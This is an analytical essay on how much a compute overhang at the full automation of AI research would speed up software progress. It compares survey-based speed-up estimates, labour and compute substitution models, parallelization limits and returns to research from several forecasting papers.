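Gradual automation makes the growth of the AI workforce less sudden, but it does not make the final workforce any smaller. If the company's chips can run a million researcher-equivalents when ASARA arrives, that total is the same whether the company starts them all that morning or adds them over the previous two years. Some jump is still likely, because ASARA would let the company run more agents than its staff can direct.

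New chips and efficiency gains also keep adding to the surplus. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If its stock of chips grows fourfold a year over the 18 months between those dates and efficiency doubles every six months, its capacity to run a given AI will grow 64-fold. Its use of agents would have to grow just as much to keep the unused share of that capacity from rising.

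## How much faster a larger research workforce makes progress

A developer that turned its overhang into a thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster, because the new researchers would share the same chips for experiments and some would duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress becomes when full automation begins, before any feedback.

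They stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They do not calculate this figure from a stock of chips. They had to pick some number because full automation could mean one slightly better AI per person or a million much better ones. For a company with 2,000 researchers, the increase gives 1.8 million researcher-equivalents, just below Chan and colleagues' range of 2 million to 200 million. The stipulation is therefore conservative if the higher workforce estimates are right.

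### Where the eightfold figure comes from

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed, and to assume that the company had enough extra compute to run the copies. The answers therefore don't account for the chips needed to run the copies. If a developer had to give up half its experiment compute to run them, and the pace of research rose with the square root of experiment compute, progress would be about 30% slower than the researchers said.

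The most cautious of the five expected three years of progress to take two years, and the boldest expected 60 years of progress in three years. Another expected a tenfold speed-up for the first three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold speed-up for the first ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden put the average speed-up at fivefold. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute, so they double the average to get a tenfold speed-up in software.

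The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as bug-free experiments and better allocation of chips. These answers gave a higher average of 14, or 28 for software. But they don't always match the researchers' overall answers. One researcher's separate estimates multiply to at least 400, though their overall answer was 20. Another's multiply to only about 1.5, though their overall answer was at least 3. With five people, a single product as high as 400 can raise the average a lot, so the overall answers seem more reliable.

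Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be waiting for experiments to run, and one said there was already a backlog. The researchers expected the biggest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But results from small experiments can be misleading about larger models. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

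AI 2027 instead asked how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of the compute. The survey answer was 40% slower, which AI 2027 converted, with some further assumptions, into a 21-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour. In the toy model of the previous section, the survey answer implies a labour exponent of about 0.8, far from the 0.3 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess of a fivefold gain from ten times the compute. If compute becomes less useful the more of it a lab has, losing nine tenths of it should slow research more than a tenfold increase speeds it up. The two answers imply the opposite, which suggests that people are mostly guessing.

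Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland have approached the problem in reverse, by imagining a slow company. In Davidson and Houlden's version, a lab has 30 times fewer researchers and each thinks 30 times more slowly. A lab of 1,000 people would shrink to 33, who together would do about as much work as one normal researcher. They would still have all the lab's chips. If this lab would make far less than an eighth of the usual progress, 900 times the labour would probably speed up research by far more than eight times.

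This is decent evidence that labour matters, but speeding researchers up may not help as much as slowing them down hurts. The slow company would leave most of its chips idle, while a lab that already runs good experiments around the clock may have less to gain from more thought. Labs have also organised themselves around their current number of people, so a company that had always been slow would cope better than one that became slow overnight.

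Most methods Davidson and Houlden list give estimates above 8. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AIs will have made many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

### How much the size of the workforce matters

If the initial speed-up is the workforce multiple raised to a power p, Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a p of 0.3. It is the product of two numbers. An exponent of 0.5 reflects the need for experiments as well as labour, and a factor of 0.6 reflects duplicated work among researchers working in parallel. With 900 times the labour,

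900^0.3 ≈ 8

and each further tenfold increase in the workforce only doubles the pace, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The table shows the speed-up across their range for p.

| Workforce compared with the human staff | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 900 times | 3 | 8 | 59 |
| 10,000 times | 4 | 16 | 250 |

At p = 0.3, a hundredfold error in the size of the workforce changes the speed-up only fourfold. An error in p can matter more. With 900 times the labour, raising p from the bottom of its range to the top increases the speed-up about twentyfold.

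This calculation treats extra copies and extra speed alike, but faster thinking doesn't make researchers get in each other's way, as adding more of them can. When Davidson and Houlden separate the two, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8, and 30 times the thinking speed multiplies that by 30^0.5 = 5.5. The combined speed-up is 15-fold, nearly twice the simpler estimate.

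The difference affects how a developer should use its overhang. In Dean's chip calculation, the faster setting ran 440 times fewer copies than the slower one, at thirty times the speed. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, having fewer copies would cut the pace of research to 16%, but the extra speed would multiply it by 5.5. The faster setting would deliver almost 90% as much progress as the slower one from a fifteenth of the tokens. A count of researcher-equivalents doesn't show this, because it adds up tokens no matter how many copies wrote them.

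### Ability matters more than numbers

AI 2027 forecasts much larger speed-ups. Dean's table gives multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027, where the multiplier is how many times faster software progresses with AI than without it. The multiplier grows 500-fold over the year, while the copies' total output grows less than fourfold, which at p = 0.3 would make research only about 1.5 times faster.

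Nearly all of that growth comes from the AIs becoming more capable. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assign a multiplier of 5 to a superhuman coder, 25 to an AI that matches the best human researcher, and 250 to one that is vastly better. By definition, all three have 30 copies per human researcher and run at 30 times human speed. The coder's multiplier is so low because coding is only part of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but the lab would still have to run the experiments and decide what to try next.

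Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. At p = 0.3, the company would need about 400 times as many researchers to get the same speedup from numbers alone.

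The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts even more weight on ability. In it, better coding helps less and less as experiments become the constraint, and the fastest takeoffs come from improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. That seems right for what happens after the first day. It also means that the 50 and the 2,000 are not effects of the compute overhang, which supplies the researchers but doesn't improve their ability.

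### A ceiling from experiments

A power law like 900^0.3 has no upper limit. With enough labour, it allows any speed at all on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and experiments are complements, there is a ceiling. Davidson illustrates this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today's levels. ρ determines how well labour can substitute for compute. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

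The formula also gives the speed-up for a particular workforce. These figures ignore duplicated work, so they are high for large numbers of copies.

| ρ | Ceiling | 100 times the labour | 900 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 8 | 17 | 36 |
| 0 | none | 10 | 30 | 100 |

At −0.4, a value that Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, a workforce a hundred times larger already achieves most of the possible speed-up, so the rest of a large overhang adds almost nothing. At −0.1, the developer would not notice the ceiling until much later.

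Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, they asked, how far did the companies shift towards compute? They report an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. (A ρ of −0.2 corresponds to 0.83.)

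Their first estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their second is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The estimates conflict because they are based on different measures of the input. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper while companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This pattern implies that companies were substituting compute for labour.

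The second counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments whose price was rising faster than wages, they must have found it hard to do without them.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

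Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection, published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, answers Epoch AI's version of it. One of Davidson's arguments is that research depends on experiments, and better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments count, and the compute each of those needs grows as fast as the models do. But according to Davidson, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen greatly over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, and algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is Davidson's best argument, and it also counts against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

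Davidson also points out that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, so their estimates are weak evidence about a 900-fold change. Those estimates also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones. A lab with abundant labour could switch to research that needs less compute, such as finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools.

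Another argument is that values of ρ below about −0.3 can be rejected because they imply that even unlimited labour would speed up research less than 10 times, which Davidson finds implausible. This argument is weaker, because the size of that ceiling is what is in dispute. Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In the table, that gives a speed-up of 10 to 30 for 900 times the labour, before any allowance for duplicated work. A compute bottleneck of that strength would therefore leave the start of an explosion mostly intact.

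### How many researchers can work at once

More chips for experiments would not remove every limit. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a finite number of researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell's counterexample is doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually several times over.

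AI research has similar chains of steps. Each step in a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can shorten each experiment only so much. A million researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a million people would.

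However, automated researchers can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating them improve. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep up with ordinary growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

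Nobody knows where the limit is. A developer that reached it could switch to fewer, faster copies, which by the earlier calculation might sacrifice little progress. This would speed up only the thinking and coding parts of research, because training runs would not finish any sooner.

### Whether progress then accelerates

The overhang determines how fast progress starts, and the returns to research determine whether it then speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden measure these returns with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement needs, so progress accelerates. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. r does not depend on the number of researchers on the first day. A developer with ten times the workforce starts about twice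 as fast, but its progress still slows if r is below 1.

With their median values, progress accelerates only mildly. They assume that software doubles every three months before ASARA, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 11 days. The next doubling is only about 3% quicker. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its ultimate limits. If those limits are 44 doublings away, as their median implies, the pace peaks about a sixth above its level just after the eightfold speed-up.

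In the median case, therefore, most of the extra progress comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress alone stayed eight times as fast for a year, it would deliver four years of overall AI progress in that year. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten will. The ten-year outcome requires returns to research to stay high, which a large workforce can't ensure.

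A large overhang would matter even if progress slowed from the start. Suppose r is 0.7 and stays there. Each doubling of software then takes about 9% longer than the last, and the pace takes more than two years to fall back to what it was before automation. By then, software has made as much progress as it would have made in nearly six years at the old pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the returns into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

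If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. With Tadepalli's central value for how well one task can replace another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks raises research capacity at most sixfold. At 90% of tasks the limit is about 370-fold, so efficiency gains keep helping only if capability also keeps rising. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Its research capacity can never exceed the sum of its human and AI researchers' capacities, and a fixed workforce makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

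Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. The efficiency figure compares growth in the output of a unit of compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

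Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. It also assumes that humans always do some of the tasks, so it describes the approach to ASARA better than what happens afterwards. Once AI can do every task, the capability condition no longer applies. Whether the workforce can keep growing on fixed chips then depends on the efficiency returns, which are too close to 1 to settle the question.
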